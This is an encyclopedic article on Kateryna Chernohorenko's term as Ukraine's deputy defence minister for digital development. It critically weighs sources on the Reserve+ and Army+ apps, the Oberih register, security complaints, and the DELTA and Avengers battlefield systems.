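# Kateryna Chernohorenko, Ukraine's Deputy Minister of Defence for Digital Development, 2023–2025

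## Career and appointment in the official records

Kateryna Chernohorenko is a Ukrainian lawyer who managed digital government services before serving as Deputy Minister of Defence for Digital Development, Digital Transformation and Digitalisation from 27 September 2023 to July 2025. Under her, the ministry launched Reserve+, an app for conscripts and reservists, and Army+, an app for serving soldiers. Some sources spell her name Chernogorenko or Chornohorenko.

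When she took the post, Ukraine was in the second year of full-scale war with Russia and still relied largely on paperwork to mobilise troops. Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad (2026), in *Apps at War*, a study from the London School of Economics and the Ukrainian policy office BRDO, describe a surge of volunteers that ebbed during 2023. The state then had to find people and call them up through local recruitment centres, using slow paper procedures inherited from Soviet times. The system has to serve over six million people liable for mobilisation and about a million in uniform. Inside the army, soldiers generated nearly 20 million paper requests a year at the peak, each of which took around 100 minutes to prepare. Many of those who joined from 2022 onwards came from the IT industry, found the paperwork a step backwards and pressed the ministry to modernise.

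Chernohorenko gave a similar account after leaving office, in GovInsider's interview *Kateryna Chernohorenko, Former Deputy Minister of Defence of Ukraine for Digital Development* (2025). She recalled days-long queues, missing files and outdated data at the enlistment offices while the front needed reinforcements. She was describing the problem her own app was meant to solve, and the ministry supplied data to Arnold and the others at the LSE who wrote about her, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

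### The post of digital deputy

The legal basis for her post is the *Деякi питання дiяльностi пiдроздiлiв з питань цифрового розвитку, цифрових трансформацiй i цифровiзацiї* (2020). This resolution, passed on 3 March 2020 by the Cabinet of Ministers, Ukraine's government, gave every ministry a deputy head for digital matters. Officials call the holder a CDTO, from the English "chief digital transformation officer". Ministries had to fit the post within their existing staff limits and budgets. Some were evidently slow to create it, because Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal later gave all of them two weeks to do so and a month to propose a candidate, according to Ukrinform's *Shmyhal orders introduction of post of deputy minister for digital affairs in*. By April 2025, ministries had 17 such deputies, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Expands CDTO for Innovation*.

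A ministry has hundreds of tasks but seldom the time or political will to work out which of them a computer could do, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training a new generation of digital government leaders*, so one member of the leadership has this as a full-time duty.

The Cabinet appoints and dismisses deputy ministers by order. *Artem ROMANIUKOV*, the Ministry of Strategic Industries of Ukraine's biography of an official who had earlier worked under Chernohorenko, cites Order No. 381-r of 21 April 2025, which made him the ministry's digital deputy. Such an order establishes who got a post and on what day, but not who designed a service or pushed it through. For that, the official record offers mainly biographies, which tend to give their subjects generous credit.

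### From law to digital services

Chernohorenko was born in 1986 in Reni, Odesa region, and received a master's degree in law from the Odesa National Law Academy in 2008. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, her official biography as deputy minister, dates her legal work to 2006–2018. Kyiv-Mohyla Academy's *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, her staff page at the university where she later taught, gives the same dates and adds that she practised as a barrister. Neither page names a firm or a field of law.

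In 2018 she moved into reform work. According to the ministry's biography, she contributed to reforms for European integration through Expert Deployment for Governance and Economic Growth (EDGE), a Canadian-Ukrainian aid project. The university's biography omits EDGE. Ukrainian News Agency's press dossier, *Chernohorenko Kateryna*, lists two undated jobs that appear in neither official biography: senior expert on product safety and consumer protection at the economy ministry, and project manager in EGAP, a Swiss-financed e-government programme that the Eastern Europe Foundation ran with the digital ministry.

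The Ministry of Digital Transformation was created in August 2019 under Mykhailo Fedorov, and Chernohorenko joined it the same year. Its best-known product is Diia, an app and web portal for civilian public services whose name stands for "The State and Me". More than 20 million people have used it since 2020. Most of the system is out of citizens' sight. Arnold and colleagues explain that it relies on state registers that exchange data, so ministries work from the same regularly updated records instead of separate files. Ukrainian law also gives electronic documents and signatures full legal force. The defence ministry later built its own apps the same way, with a personal account on the phone and a state register behind it.

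Chernohorenko's biographies connect her with three services from this period:

- eMaliatko ("e-baby") lets the parents of a newborn child register the birth online.
- Electronic sick leave replaced the paper certificate that an employee carried from the doctor to the employer.
- The COVID certificate in Diia let people show their certificate on a phone.

Sources differ on how large her part was. The Ministry of Defence biography places her in "the reform team that launched" the services, and the Kyiv-Mohyla Academy page says she took part in the launch. The ministry's announcement of her appointment, *The World Bank, the Army of Drones, the Ukrainian Veterans Foundation* (2023), calls her the "project coordinator" of all three. Speakers' pages credit her with a larger role. *Kateryna Chernohorenko* (2024), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, describes her as "spearheading" the launches,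 and a later profile, Stanford University's *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, calls her "the architect of Ukraine's digital transformation".

The descriptions of Chernohorenko as a "coordinator" and "member of a team" have the best support. They are consistent with each other and with the job title given in Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet appoints Dzhyhyr, Kalmykov, Chernohorenko as dpty defense ministers*, which is project manager at the digital ministry. Project managers can strongly influence whether a service appears, but the digital ministry had its own minister throughout, and nothing in the official biographies supports calling her an "architect".

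The sources also disagree about when she started. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine wrote in its announcement that she had coordinated the three services "since 2018". That cannot be right for COVID certificates, which did not exist in 2018. It might be right for eMaliatko or sick leave if she began working on them under a donor project and continued at the digital ministry, though no source reports this. Several news outlets repeated the 2018 date in September 2023, but they took it from the announcement, so they are not independent evidence. The Ukrainian News Agency dossier lists her at the digital ministry from 2018 to 2023, but the ministry did not exist until August 2019. Both official biographies give 2019, as does e-Governance Conference's *Kateryna Chernohorenko* (2025), so 2019 is the better date.

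### The Army of Drones

In 2022 Chernohorenko completed a second master's degree, in public administration, at Kyiv-Mohyla Academy. Russia's full-scale invasion that February turned her work towards military technology, and in July she took charge of the Army of Drones, a state project to supply drones to Ukrainian forces.

When Chernohorenko left his team, Fedorov described the growth of the Army of Drones in remarks quoted in Telishevska's *The Cabinet of Ministers appointed new deputy ministers of defense of Ukraine*, on the news site Babel. He said the project began by raising money for drones and became a major government programme that bought aircraft for the forces and went as far as strikes on Russian territory. He credited "Kateryna and the 'Army of Drones' team". Fedorov is a friendly source, since he was praising a colleague on her promotion and the project was also his own ministry's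 success, but as her superior he had direct knowledge of who ran what.

Chernohorenko headed the Army of Drones project from July 2022, which is as well established as anything in her career before 2023. Every account that describes her role has her leading the project, but fewer credit her with starting it. According to her Ministry of Defence biography, she "initiated the implementation", and the ICDS page credits her with "initiating the launch". Kyiv-Mohyla's page, written after she left office, mentions only that she led it. Whose idea the project was remains open, since even the ministry's phrase could mean that she began implementing someone else's idea.

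In 2023 she also became an unpaid adviser to Fedorov, who by then was both digital minister and a deputy prime minister.

### September 2023: a new minister and new deputies

After a series of scandals over army procurement, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced on 3 September 2023 that he would replace the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov. Parliament removed Reznikov on 5 September and the next day approved Rustem Umerov, until then head of the State Property Fund. On 18 September the Cabinet dismissed six deputy defence ministers and the ministry's state secretary. Among them was Vitalii Deineha, deputy minister for digital development, whose title Chernohorenko would take over. Cabinet minister Oleh Nemchinov published the official list of dismissals, which appears in Ukrainska Pravda's *Government dismisses Hanna Maliar and the rest of former Defence Minister Reznikov's* (2023).

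It is less clear why all six left on the same day. Hromadske's *Ukrainian government dismisses Malyar and other deputy defense ministers* cites a ministry source who said the law required it. Under Article 9 of the law on central executive bodies, the source said, a minister's deputies lose their posts when the minister does. Court's (2023) Kyiv Independent report, *Media*, relayed a different account, in which Umerov had asked the six to resign voluntarily. The legal explanation is incomplete. As the source described it, Article 9 also covers the first deputy minister, but RBC-Ukraine's *Dismissed defense deputy ministers will not be reappointed, sources* pointed out that the first deputy, Oleksandr Pavliuk, kept his job. The agency's unnamed government sources took this as a sign that the dismissals were more than a formality and that the six would not return. Umerov evidently had some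 choice. None of these reports gives a reason specific to Deineha or his digital work.

Nine days later, on 27 September, the Cabinet filled three of the places. Oliynyk (2023), in *Ukrainian government appoints new deputy defence ministers*, names Chernohorenko and two others:

- Yurii Dzhyhyr, a former deputy finance minister who had spent three years advising the World Bank on health-care finance, took charge of finance.
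- Nataliia Kalmykova, executive director of the Ukrainian Veterans Fund and a former adviser to the commander of the Ground Forces, took charge of social development.

On 5 October the Cabinet appointed three more deputy defence ministers, Stanislav Haider, Dmytro Klimenkov and Lieutenant General Ivan Havryliuk, who was responsible for military and technical policy (Mazurenko, 2023, *Cabinet of Ministers appoints three more deputy defence ministers*). Chernohorenko thus joined an almost entirely new leadership, a few weeks after the minister did.

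### Portfolio, team and colleagues

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine published Chernohorenko's tasks on the day of her appointment, grouped under people, technologies and processes. The tasks for people were an electronic system of personnel records, an electronic military ID, and digital working in hospitals and in the military medical commissions, which decide whether a person is fit to serve. The technology tasks were the full introduction of DELTA, the battlefield management system, and the "legalisation" of two other combat programs, Kropyva and eRockets. The word "legalisation" suggests that units were already using both programs without formal approval. The process tasks were to end paper reporting and to digitise supply and recruitment.

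This was a list of intentions, and it overlapped with other people's portfolios. Kalmykova's portfolio in the same announcement included the "digitalisation and reform" of the medical commissions and the digitisation of personnel management. The Kyiv-Mohyla Academy page nevertheless lists the reform of the medical commissions among the things Chernohorenko initiated. Both women may have a fair claim to it, but the portfolios of September 2023 cannot show which of them did more.

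Chernohorenko's and Valerii Churkin's responsibilities also overlapped on innovation. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense plans to replace Kateryna Chernogorenko and Valery Churkin* describes Churkin as deputy minister for innovation, while the ICDS page of September 2024 lists innovations among Chernohorenko's main areas. In April 2025 the government increased this overlap by making digital deputies in general responsible for innovation policy. According to Digital State UA, the new duties included defence technology, AI and robotics.

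She led more than 400 specialists, according to *Ukraine's deputy defense minister for digital affairs steps down*, which Daryna Antoniuk wrote for the cybersecurity news site The Record when Chernohorenko announced her departure. The main unit under Chernohorenko was the Directorate of Digital Transformation in the Defence Sector, which predated her tenure. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine first approved the directorate's regulation, *Положення про Директорат цифрової трансформації у сфері оборони Міністерства оборони України* (2023), on 8 August 2023, while Reznikov was still minister.

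Under a 2025 revision of the regulation, the directorate answers to the minister. The digital deputy "directs and coordinates" it, proposes its structure for the minister to approve, and approves the security requirements for the ministry's information systems. The directorate helps draft laws, organises software development and upgrades, and carries out the ministry's duties as legal holder of Oberih, the register of people liable for military service. On paper, then, Chernohorenko directed the work while a director managed it day to day.

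For most of her term that director was Artem Romaniukov, who held the post from December 2023 to April 2025. A former software engineer, he had helped to run SaveDnipro, a civic group that built an air-quality monitoring service, before he volunteered for the army on 27 February 2022 and served in an artillery reconnaissance brigade. His biography at the Ministry of Strategic Industries of Ukraine lists the launch of Reserve+ and Army+ under his time as director, while Chernohorenko's lists it under her time as deputy minister, and both are accurate about the dates. When he left, Romaniukov thanked the ministry's whole digital team in a post that dev.ua reproduced in *Another IT worker who created "Reserve+" and "Army+" has left the Ministry*.

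Oleh Berestovyi, head of the ministry's IT department, announced his departure on 18 April 2025, three days before Romaniukov's new appointment. The revised regulation bears the name of an acting director, Colonel Roman Hrytskyi, and probably dates from the months that followed. Romaniukov returned to his old job in August 2025, after Chernohorenko had left. In dev.ua's *The Directorate of Digital Transformation of the Ministry of Defense has a*, he attributed his return to the government's decision to merge the Ministry of Strategic Industries into the Ministry of Defence.

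## Apps for conscripts and soldiers: usage figures, studies and complaints

Chernohorenko's team built Reserve+ to meet a legal deadline. On 11 April 2024 parliament passed a mobilisation law that required men aged 18 to 60 to update the address, phone number and email address on their military records between 18 May and 16 July. Reserve+ came out on 18 May, and Army+ followed in August.

### Reserve+ and the Oberih register

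Oberih has a record for each person liable for service, mostly men aged 17 to 60. Parliament created the register in 2017, and it came into use in stages from March 2022. Each record includes the person's military specialty, fitness for service and any deferment. Arnold and colleagues count more than a dozen other state registers and databases that exchange data with Oberih, including those for taxpayers, civil status and health. Oberih can therefore confirm that a man has three children, one of the 35 grounds for deferment, without his taking birth certificates to an office.

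Reserve+ lets people see and partly correct their own record:

1. The user logs in through BankID, a system in which a bank confirms the customer's identity.
2. The user confirms or changes the address, phone number and email address, and the app sends them to Oberih.
3. The app fetches the rest of the record and displays it, including the user's recruitment centre and whether the police are looking for the user.
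4. From this record the app generates an electronic military registration document with a photo and a QR code.

A Cabinet resolution of 16 May 2024 gave the electronic document in Reserve+ the same legal force as the paper one, and the QR code followed a month after the launch. Police officers and recruitment centre employees scan the code with Reserve+ to see whether the document is valid. The system rejects the document if its data are missing or out of date. The check matters because a screen is easy to imitate. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine reported on a suspect who allegedly sold a copy of the app to at least 20 men (*In Cherkasy region, law enforcement officers exposed a man*). According to ITC.ua, the team based the document's design on the COVID certificate, so it drew quite directly on Chernohorenko's earlier work.

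The ministry later added services that let users request a deferment, get a referral to a military medical commission, check whether a paper summons is genuine, pay fines and apply for army vacancies. Users can also report errors. When the ministry presented the app to parliament's digital transformation committee on 4 June 2024, Chernohorenko gave the example of a surname with two wrong letters. The user reports the error in the app, and a recruitment centre employee looks up the correct spelling in the population register. However, only an employee can change a military specialty.

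MPs at that hearing asked who had paid for the app. It cost 3.4 million hryvnias (about $86,000), none of it from the state budget, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The development of the Reserve app cost over UAH 3.4 million* (2024). When the MP Volodymyr Ariev pressed for names, Oleksii Dorohan, the director of BRDO and an unpaid adviser to Chernohorenko, answered that a charity for Ukraine's defence capability had provided the money. BRDO had hired several contractors and donated the finished software to the ministry.

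BRDO signed the development contract on 11 April, the day parliament passed the law and 37 days before the launch. The ministry's side said a state tender would have taken too long. Ariev replied that everyone had known the law was coming and that special wartime procurement rules existed. Because the app was donated, the ministry got it quickly and cheaply but did not choose the contractors, even though the app was connected to the military register. Dorohan did not name them at the hearing but promised to do so later.

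### A soldier's request in Army+

In Army+, a soldier chooses a type of request, such as annual leave, and enters the details required for it. The soldier photographs any supporting documents, selects the right commander from a directory and signs electronically. The commander approves or rejects the request in the app and must give a reason for a rejection. Commanders can process up to 40 requests at once. Since late 2024 they have had 72 hours to answer, after which the system flags the delay. The soldier can track the request on the phone and resubmit it if it is rejected.

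Transfers to another unit go straight to the Armed Forces Personnel Centre, which also has 72 hours to decide. A soldier may request only one a year, cannot use the app to move from a combat unit to a support unit, and may be refused if the current unit is short of people. Arnold and colleagues report more than 55,000 transfers by the end of 2025. A move took two weeks on average, compared with three to nine months before. Roman Zahorodnii, who heads the Army+ product team, told them that transfers had probably prevented about 30,000 desertions. He was assessing his own product, and Arnold and colleagues do not explain how he arrived at the number.

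The app handled a small part of the army's paperwork when Chernohorenko left. She reported 500,000 electronic requests from more than 1,500 units in its first ten months (UNN, *500,000 e-reports have been submitted by military personnel through "Army+"*). That is a rate of 600,000 a year, about 3% of the peak of nearly 20 million paper requests. Use grew after her departure. *Ukraine's military goes paperless as Defense Ministry digitizes personnel and supply logistics* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives a total of 1.3 million requests by January 2026, while Arnold and colleagues give 1.5 million for 2025 alone. These figures conflict, though both come from the ministry, and even the higher one is under 8% of the peak.

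Chernohorenko also listed DOT-Chain among her results. The State Rear Operator built this online ordering system for the non-lethal supplies it buys for the army. The Defence Procurement Agency extended the idea to weapons with DOT-Chain Defence, a marketplace it began testing with 12 brigades in July 2025.

### The argument of "Digitize or die"

In July 2025 the American news site Breaking Defense published *Digitize or die*, an op-ed in which Chernohorenko explained to other countries' militaries why such systems matter. She argues that bureaucracy kills, and "not metaphorically". In 2022 a recruitment centre could process only 20 to 40 people a day. Some summonses went to people who had died, and soldiers waited weeks to change units. An army that cannot find or move its people will be short of troops where it needs them, however good its weapons are. She therefore wants armies to test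 their administration as they test other kinds of readiness, for example by checking whether three million citizens could update their records in 60 days.

The reasoning is plausible, but she cites no case in which a delay led to a death. The most direct link between paperwork and danger is in *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper reports that soldiers sometimes had to get paper requests from frontline positions to command posts more than 100 kilometres away, and that the journey put them at risk. It gives no casualty figures.

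Chernohorenko's main example is the two-month update in 2024. She writes that the app handled 3.4 million people, while the country's 178 recruitment centres handled 728,000. That is about 4,090 people per centre, or 68 a day over 60 days. At that rate, the centres would have needed more than nine months to process the people who used the app.

She leaves out a third channel. People could also update their records at civilian service centres, the offices where Ukrainians handle other official business. The ministry's own count, which appears in Ukrainian News' *4.7 million persons liable for military service update their data* (2024), also differs from hers:

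| Channel | Ministry's count | Other official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve+ | 3,028,066 | 3.4 million (Chernohorenko) |
| Civilian service centres | 1,152,227 | over 1.4 million (digital ministry) |
| Recruitment centres | 510,203 | 728,000 (Chernohorenko) |

None of the sources explains the gap. The higher figures may include people who updated their data more than once. This would fit ITC.ua's August 2024 report that Reserve+ had 3.2 million users, fewer than the 3.4 million in the op-ed. Based on the ministry's count, the recruitment centres' rate falls to about 48 people a day. Chernohorenko had assumed nearly the same rate on 4 July 2024, when she estimated that the centres would need over 235 days for two million people (quoted in Komersant Ukrainian, *It became known how many people updated their data in the Reserve*, 2024).

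In both sets of figures, the app served most of the people, about 65% by the ministry's count. But the civilian centres served more than twice as many people as the recruitment centres. Without the app, the state could still have used more than 178 offices.

Her estimate of the time saved is much harder to support. She writes that Reserve+ and Army+ had saved soldiers and officials over 70 million hours, worth more than 8 billion hryvnias ($200 million), or about 114 hryvnias an hour. She does not explain how she calculated the hours or their value.

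CSIS's figure of 100 minutes to prepare a paper request allows a rough check of the claimed 70 million hours saved. If Army+ had saved all of that time on each of its 500,000 requests, soldiers would have gained about 830,000 hours, little more than 1% of the total. Commanders and clerks saved time too, but even five times the soldiers' saving would leave over 90% of the total to Reserve+. BRDO counted just over four million Reserve+ users in June 2025, so the app would have had to save around 16 or 17 hours per user, including officials' time. Someone who avoided a two-day queue or several trips for a deferment might have saved that much, but it looks high as an average because many users could have gone to a civilian centre instead. Until someone publishes the calculation, the 70 million hours are best treated as a campaigning figure.

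### The CSIS and LSE studies

CSIS counted over 800,000 Army+ users and 42 types of request. By 28 July 2025, the ministry had run 18 surveys in the app and received more than 370,000 responses. Soldiers used the surveys to ask for drone training and to complain about secure messaging in DELTA. In response, the ministry added a course on flying drones, and the developers improved the messaging.

The study's data all come from interviews with the ministry, the armed forces and the Defence Procurement Agency, so it does not independently confirm the ministry's figures. Bondar overstates her evidence when she calls the surveys "a reliable instrument". The average survey drew about 20,500 responses, under 3% of users, and she does not describe how the ministry chose respondents or whether they resembled the rest of the army.

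Arnold and colleagues rely on legal analysis, published reports, ministry data and eight interviews from February and March 2026. Three interviewees worked at the ministry, two worked at BRDO, and the others were a parliamentary adviser, an academic and a member of Come Back Alive, a foundation that supports the army. Two of the study's three authors also work at BRDO, which donated Reserve+ to the ministry. The study is a good guide to the law and to how the apps work, but some of its praise for them comes from people who helped to make them.

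In their view, the main achievement of Reserve+ was filling the gaps in Oberih. About 3.5 million people had registered in the app by the end of 2024, and another 2.5 million registered in 2025. By February 2026, more than 60% of new deferment applications started in the app, and the system extended about 90% of existing deferments automatically. Artem Romaniukov, the director under Chernohorenko, told them that deferments had once taken up 70% of recruitment centres' work.

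They also make a broader argument about what they call adaptive governance. When parliament or the Cabinet changes a rule, the ministry can change the form in the app within days, and everyone then follows the same procedure. The app records each decision, which makes it harder for an official to lose a file or sell a favour. They argue that people who can see the rules being applied equally should be readier to accept a long mobilisation. The first two points follow from the app's design, but the third is a claim about public opinion that they don't support with any survey of conscripts.

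The paper acknowledges limits to what the apps can do. Soldiers still have no end date for their service, and an app cannot provide one. Some recruitment officers still use aggressive tactics in the street. Ukraine's human rights ombudsman received 6,127 complaints in 2025, many of them about detention, careless medical examinations and mishandled deferments. Some people cannot or do not want to use an app. The paper also warns that a single system holding so much personal data could be just as useful to a less democratic government, that standard forms leave little room for unusual cases, and that the ministry risked introducing enforcement tools faster than visible improvements in service.

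### Privacy and security

Users initially rated Reserve+ poorly. Gizmodo's *Reading the 1-Star Reviews of Ukraine’s Military Conscription App* reported averages of 2.3 out of 5 on Google Play and 2.2 on Apple's App Store soon after the launch. Nearly all the reviews gave either one star or five. Many unhappy reviewers reported technical faults, but others objected to conscription itself, so the ratings are a poor measure of the software.

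Kostiantyn Korsun, a Ukrainian cybersecurity expert, called the app a "catastrophe" in a radio interview summarised by Sheludchenko (2024) in *Disaster without legal consequences*. He said the developers had rushed to release it on the law's first day and had not prepared the BankID login for the number of users they could expect. He also said they had built it from an unfinished school diary app called Mriia ("Dream") and offered technical support through Telegram. According to Korsun, users could not find out who managed their data or how, and the ministry had published nothing about how it protected the system.

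Chernohorenko said publicly that the app was "completely safe" and had all the necessary state approvals, according to UNN's *Reserve+ application does not pose security risks to personal data of Ukrainians*. The ministry's team gave the parliamentary committee a more useful answer, conceding that no system is fully secure but saying that nobody had yet got past BankID or into Oberih. They addressed Korsun's question about storage by explaining that the app's server passes data between the phone and the register without storing them, and that Oberih runs on a closed network. They acknowledged that the same developers had worked on Mriia and that traces of it might have slipped into an early version, but denied that the two apps shared any working code. When an MP asked how long they had tested the app's security before the launch, they gave no length of time, which left Korsun's complaint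 about haste unanswered.

The ministry closed its support channel on Telegram because it could not guarantee the security of users' data there. Pro-Russian fraudsters then took over the abandoned name, set up a fake support bot and used it to send files to users, as UNN's *Ministry of Defense on alleged hacking of Reserve+* reported in October 2024. Telegram deleted the bot at the ministry's request. The ministry stressed that the app itself was unaffected, but users who had opened the files could still have been at risk.

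The evidence for a leak from Reserve+ is weak. Tables of conscripts' supposed data appeared online within weeks of the app's launch. Oleh Berestovyi, the ministry's head of IT, told the committee that the names in them did not match the taxpayer numbers and that the holders of those numbers had never updated their data in the app. Pro-Moscow hackers later claimed to have sold data from Reserve+, but The Record noted that they provided no proof.

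In June 2025 Telegram channels alleged that Reserve+ tracked its users' location. The ministry blamed a Russian information operation and said the app asks for access only to the camera and notifications, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Defense answered whether “Reserve” tracks users’ geolocation* (2025). Users can check these permissions in their phone settings.

Reserve+ suffered its most serious disruption in December 2024. The Record reported that a Russia-linked attack on Ukraine's state registries disrupted the app and halted draft deferments. Chernohorenko had told the committee that data should do the running around instead of people, and the attack exposed the weakness of that design. A deferment may depend on several registers, and the process can stop when one fails, even if nobody has broken into Oberih. Arnold and colleagues discuss this danger but write that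 the system has stayed functional under constant Russian attack, which is too generous given that deferments stopped.

### Wrong records, summonses and fines

When people first opened Reserve+, many found themselves listed as wanted by the police. The app should show this status only after a recruitment centre has asked the police to find someone. According to Sheludchenko, Chernohorenko said that centres had done so in about 25% of cases. She said in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ministry of Defence dispels 5 myths about the Reserve app* (2024) that by 7 June 2024 the ministry had removed the label from 710,000 people and notified them. She blamed human error in the register, Oberih, and credited the app with revealing it. Both points are fair, but the ministry was the register's legal holder, so it was also responsible for the bad data.

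Many men feared that updating their data would bring a summons. Chernohorenko replied that none of the first 2.7 million people to update had received a summons and that updating did not speed up a call-up, according to Online.ua's *Almost 3 million Ukrainians updated their military data with Reserv+ app*. She did not explain how the ministry had checked this. The reassurance was also only short-term, because addresses were collected so that recruitment centres could reach people.

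There was also concern about fines, which were 17,000 to 25,500 hryvnias for men who missed the deadline. Ariev told the committee that the app could not complete the update for some people, who then had to queue at a recruitment centre and might not get in on time. He had proposed extending the deadline to 150 days, but Chernohorenko saw no grounds for that. She said the law required only three contact details and people had three places to provide them. She did not address the people for whom the app had failed.

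In an April 2025 interview, reported in dev.ua's *Chernogorenko* (2025), she promised that Reserve+ would later show users which rule they had broken and let them pay the fine online at half price. Reserve+ added the option that summer, with the discount for those who paid within 20 days. It spares people a trip to the recruitment centre and tells them what they are paying for. It also makes fines easier for the state to collect, which is why Arnold and colleagues recommend pairing such tools with better services.

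### Making recruitment centres optional

In the same interview, Chernohorenko said that recruitment centres "should become optional", with every service they provide also available online. She said one deferment in three already went through Reserve+, which had saved 330,000 people a visit. About 1,000 military medical commissions had begun entering their decisions in an electronic system that sends them directly to Oberih.

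She was talking about visits, not military service, and some visits will remain. A doctor has to examine a conscript in person, and she told parliament that only a recruitment centre employee can assign a military specialty. The ministry has since considered replacing the centres with other physical offices. Korabelov.info's *The Ministry of Defense wants "Reserve Offices+" instead of recruitment centers* describes a May 2026 proposal to divide the centres' work between recruitment offices and support offices and name the new network after the app.

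## Battlefield software, AI and cyber defence in official statements

Chernohorenko was also responsible for software that soldiers use in combat, such as DELTA. Outsiders can check much less about it than about apps like Reserve+, which millions of people could use and complain about. Only the armed forces and their partners see DELTA at work, so nearly every figure for its results comes from the ministry that runs it.

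### What she inherited and what grew under her

DELTA is a digital map of the war with a growing set of programs around it. A soldier opens it on a phone, tablet or laptop and chooses what to display, such as enemy equipment, trenches or jamming stations. Drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units supply the data, and centres in eight cities along the front combine it. Senior commanders see more than junior ones. The servers are abroad, out of reach of Russian strikes, so units need an internet connection, which Starlink satellites usually provide.

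This description comes from CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, whose title refers to the US military's slow-moving plan to connect all its services in one command network. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started DELTA in 2016 for soldiers fighting in Donbas, and the defence ministry's Innovation Center took it over in 2023. CSIS gives no month, so the handover may have come before or after Chernohorenko took office that September. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) credits the centre with leading the work since 2016, probably counting the volunteers' years as the centre's.

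Either way, she inherited a working system. Its developers had added more than 40 features in 2022 alone. Her task on appointment was DELTA's "full introduction", and several steps towards that fall within her term:

- By August 2024 the armed forces, National Guard, border guards and police had officially adopted the system.
- In 2024 the developers integrated Vezha, a video-streaming program that a Territorial Defence battalion had written for itself.
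- At a NATO exercise in July 2024, Ukrainian engineers tested DELTA's data exchange against five standards in 13 areas. In 2019 they had tested one standard in one area.
- In September 2024 the Ukrainian navy used DELTA to coordinate more than 50 unmanned craft at an exercise in Portugal.

Her Stanford University profile fairly describes her as having "scaled" DELTA. It also states that 90% of the armed forces' units use the system and that it is officially certified to NATO standards. The 90% figure depends on what counts as use, since a brigade might qualify if only a few officers open the map. When CSIS wrote, the developers were still aiming for 100,000 users, about a tenth of the people in uniform. The number had passed 200,000 by June 2026, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). CSIS and NATO describe successful tests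 of whether DELTA can exchange data with allied systems, which is not the same as certification.

DELTA had still not been fully introduced when she left. In August 2025 the new defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered the armed forces to use it at every level and called it their only source for exchanging data. Rozouvan wrote in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers’ across AFU*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, that it was unclear when this would happen or whether DELTA would become the main command system. Many units also rely on Kropyva, a program that first became popular with the artillery.

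### From drone video to a strike

Avengers, the AI software that looks for military vehicles in video, also predates Chernohorenko's term. Maksym Korzhenevsky, who led its creation, says in dev.ua's *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022* that he pitched it to the digital ministry in April 2022 because he found that ministry easier to persuade than the defence ministry, and the defence ministry easier than the General Staff. He credits the digital ministry's first deputy minister and does not name Chernohorenko, who worked there at the time.

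The first version was trained on footage from roadside cameras, which filmed Russian columns as they drove through northern Ukraine. After the Russians retreated from there, the cameras had little left to film, and the team had to start again with drone footage, in which the same tank can appear at any angle and size. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, volunteers and private companies labelled vehicles in the footage using common rules, and the team kept a separate set of test images, including some of tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The team then trained many small models, each for one kind of footage, because these proved more accurate than a single large one.

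The two CSIS papers and the ministry's announcement of Target Hub, DELTA's module for planning strikes, together show how a target passes through the system:

1. A drone crew streams video to Vezha. AI ranks the streams, so that fighting or moving vehicles get attention before empty fields.
2. Avengers marks objects that look like enemy equipment. This takes a lot of computing power, so the team saves the later, more thorough analysis for footage that people find hard to read, such as low-resolution video from high altitude.
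3. Operators watch the stream, classify what they see and log it. The entry appears on DELTA's map with a screenshot.
4. In Target Hub, a unit turns the object on the map into a target, gives it a priority and assigns it. Neighbouring units can see that someone is already dealing with it.
5. The unit attacks, for example with a drone or artillery. Drone crews schedule their flights in another module, Mission Control, so that they do not jam each other.

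People make the decisions in the last three steps. When CSIS studied the system, operators still did most of the classifying and logging, and a human decided whether to attack. The software has some influence before that because it ranks the streams, and an operator is less likely to notice a tank in a stream ranked low.

Chernohorenko presented Target Hub as a way to avoid duplicated effort and prioritise targets. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, two of its technology centres and an electronic support unit built the module, with advice from combat units including the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade. The announcement does not specify who must approve a strike. It lists connections to Vezha and Mission Control as future work, so the tools were still partly separate at launch.

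### What the figures count

The ministry and its leaders published these results for DELTA and Avengers:

| Date | Claim |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Avengers detects 12,000 enemy vehicles and other equipment a week |
| Before July 2025 | Avengers identifies 70% of enemy equipment in video and takes 2.2 seconds per item |
| July 2025 | DELTA helps destroy more than 2,000 targets a day (Chernohorenko) |
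| August 2025 | DELTA helped verify and destroy over 500,000 targets in a year (Shmyhal) |
| October 2025 | DELTA verified over 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets in two months (Shmyhal) |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine published the figure of 12,000 detections a week under Chernohorenko's name without explaining whether a tank that drones film on three different days counts once or three times. It also did not report how many detections operators later rejected. CSIS reports that military personnel add more than 600,000 enemy objects to DELTA every month. Avengers detects about 52,000 a month, or 9% of that. The comparison is rough because the 600,000 may include objects other than equipment, but it fits the finding that people still did most of the work.

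Sources differ on the claim of 2,000 targets a day. Chernohorenko said more than 2,000 were destroyed daily, and The Record reported that she partly credited AI. Digital State, a government website, says "up to 2,000" were neutralised. Shmyhal's yearly total, reported in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real*, works out at about 1,400 a day. His October figure works out at about 2,100 a day, but it includes damaged targets. A quarter of the October total were people, and excluding people brings the rate to about 1,600 a day.

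The phrase "with DELTA's help" is a larger problem, because it could cover almost any strike by a unit that had the map open. The ministry has not estimated how many of these targets its forces would have hit without DELTA. Shmyhal called the October targets "verified" but did not describe the checks.

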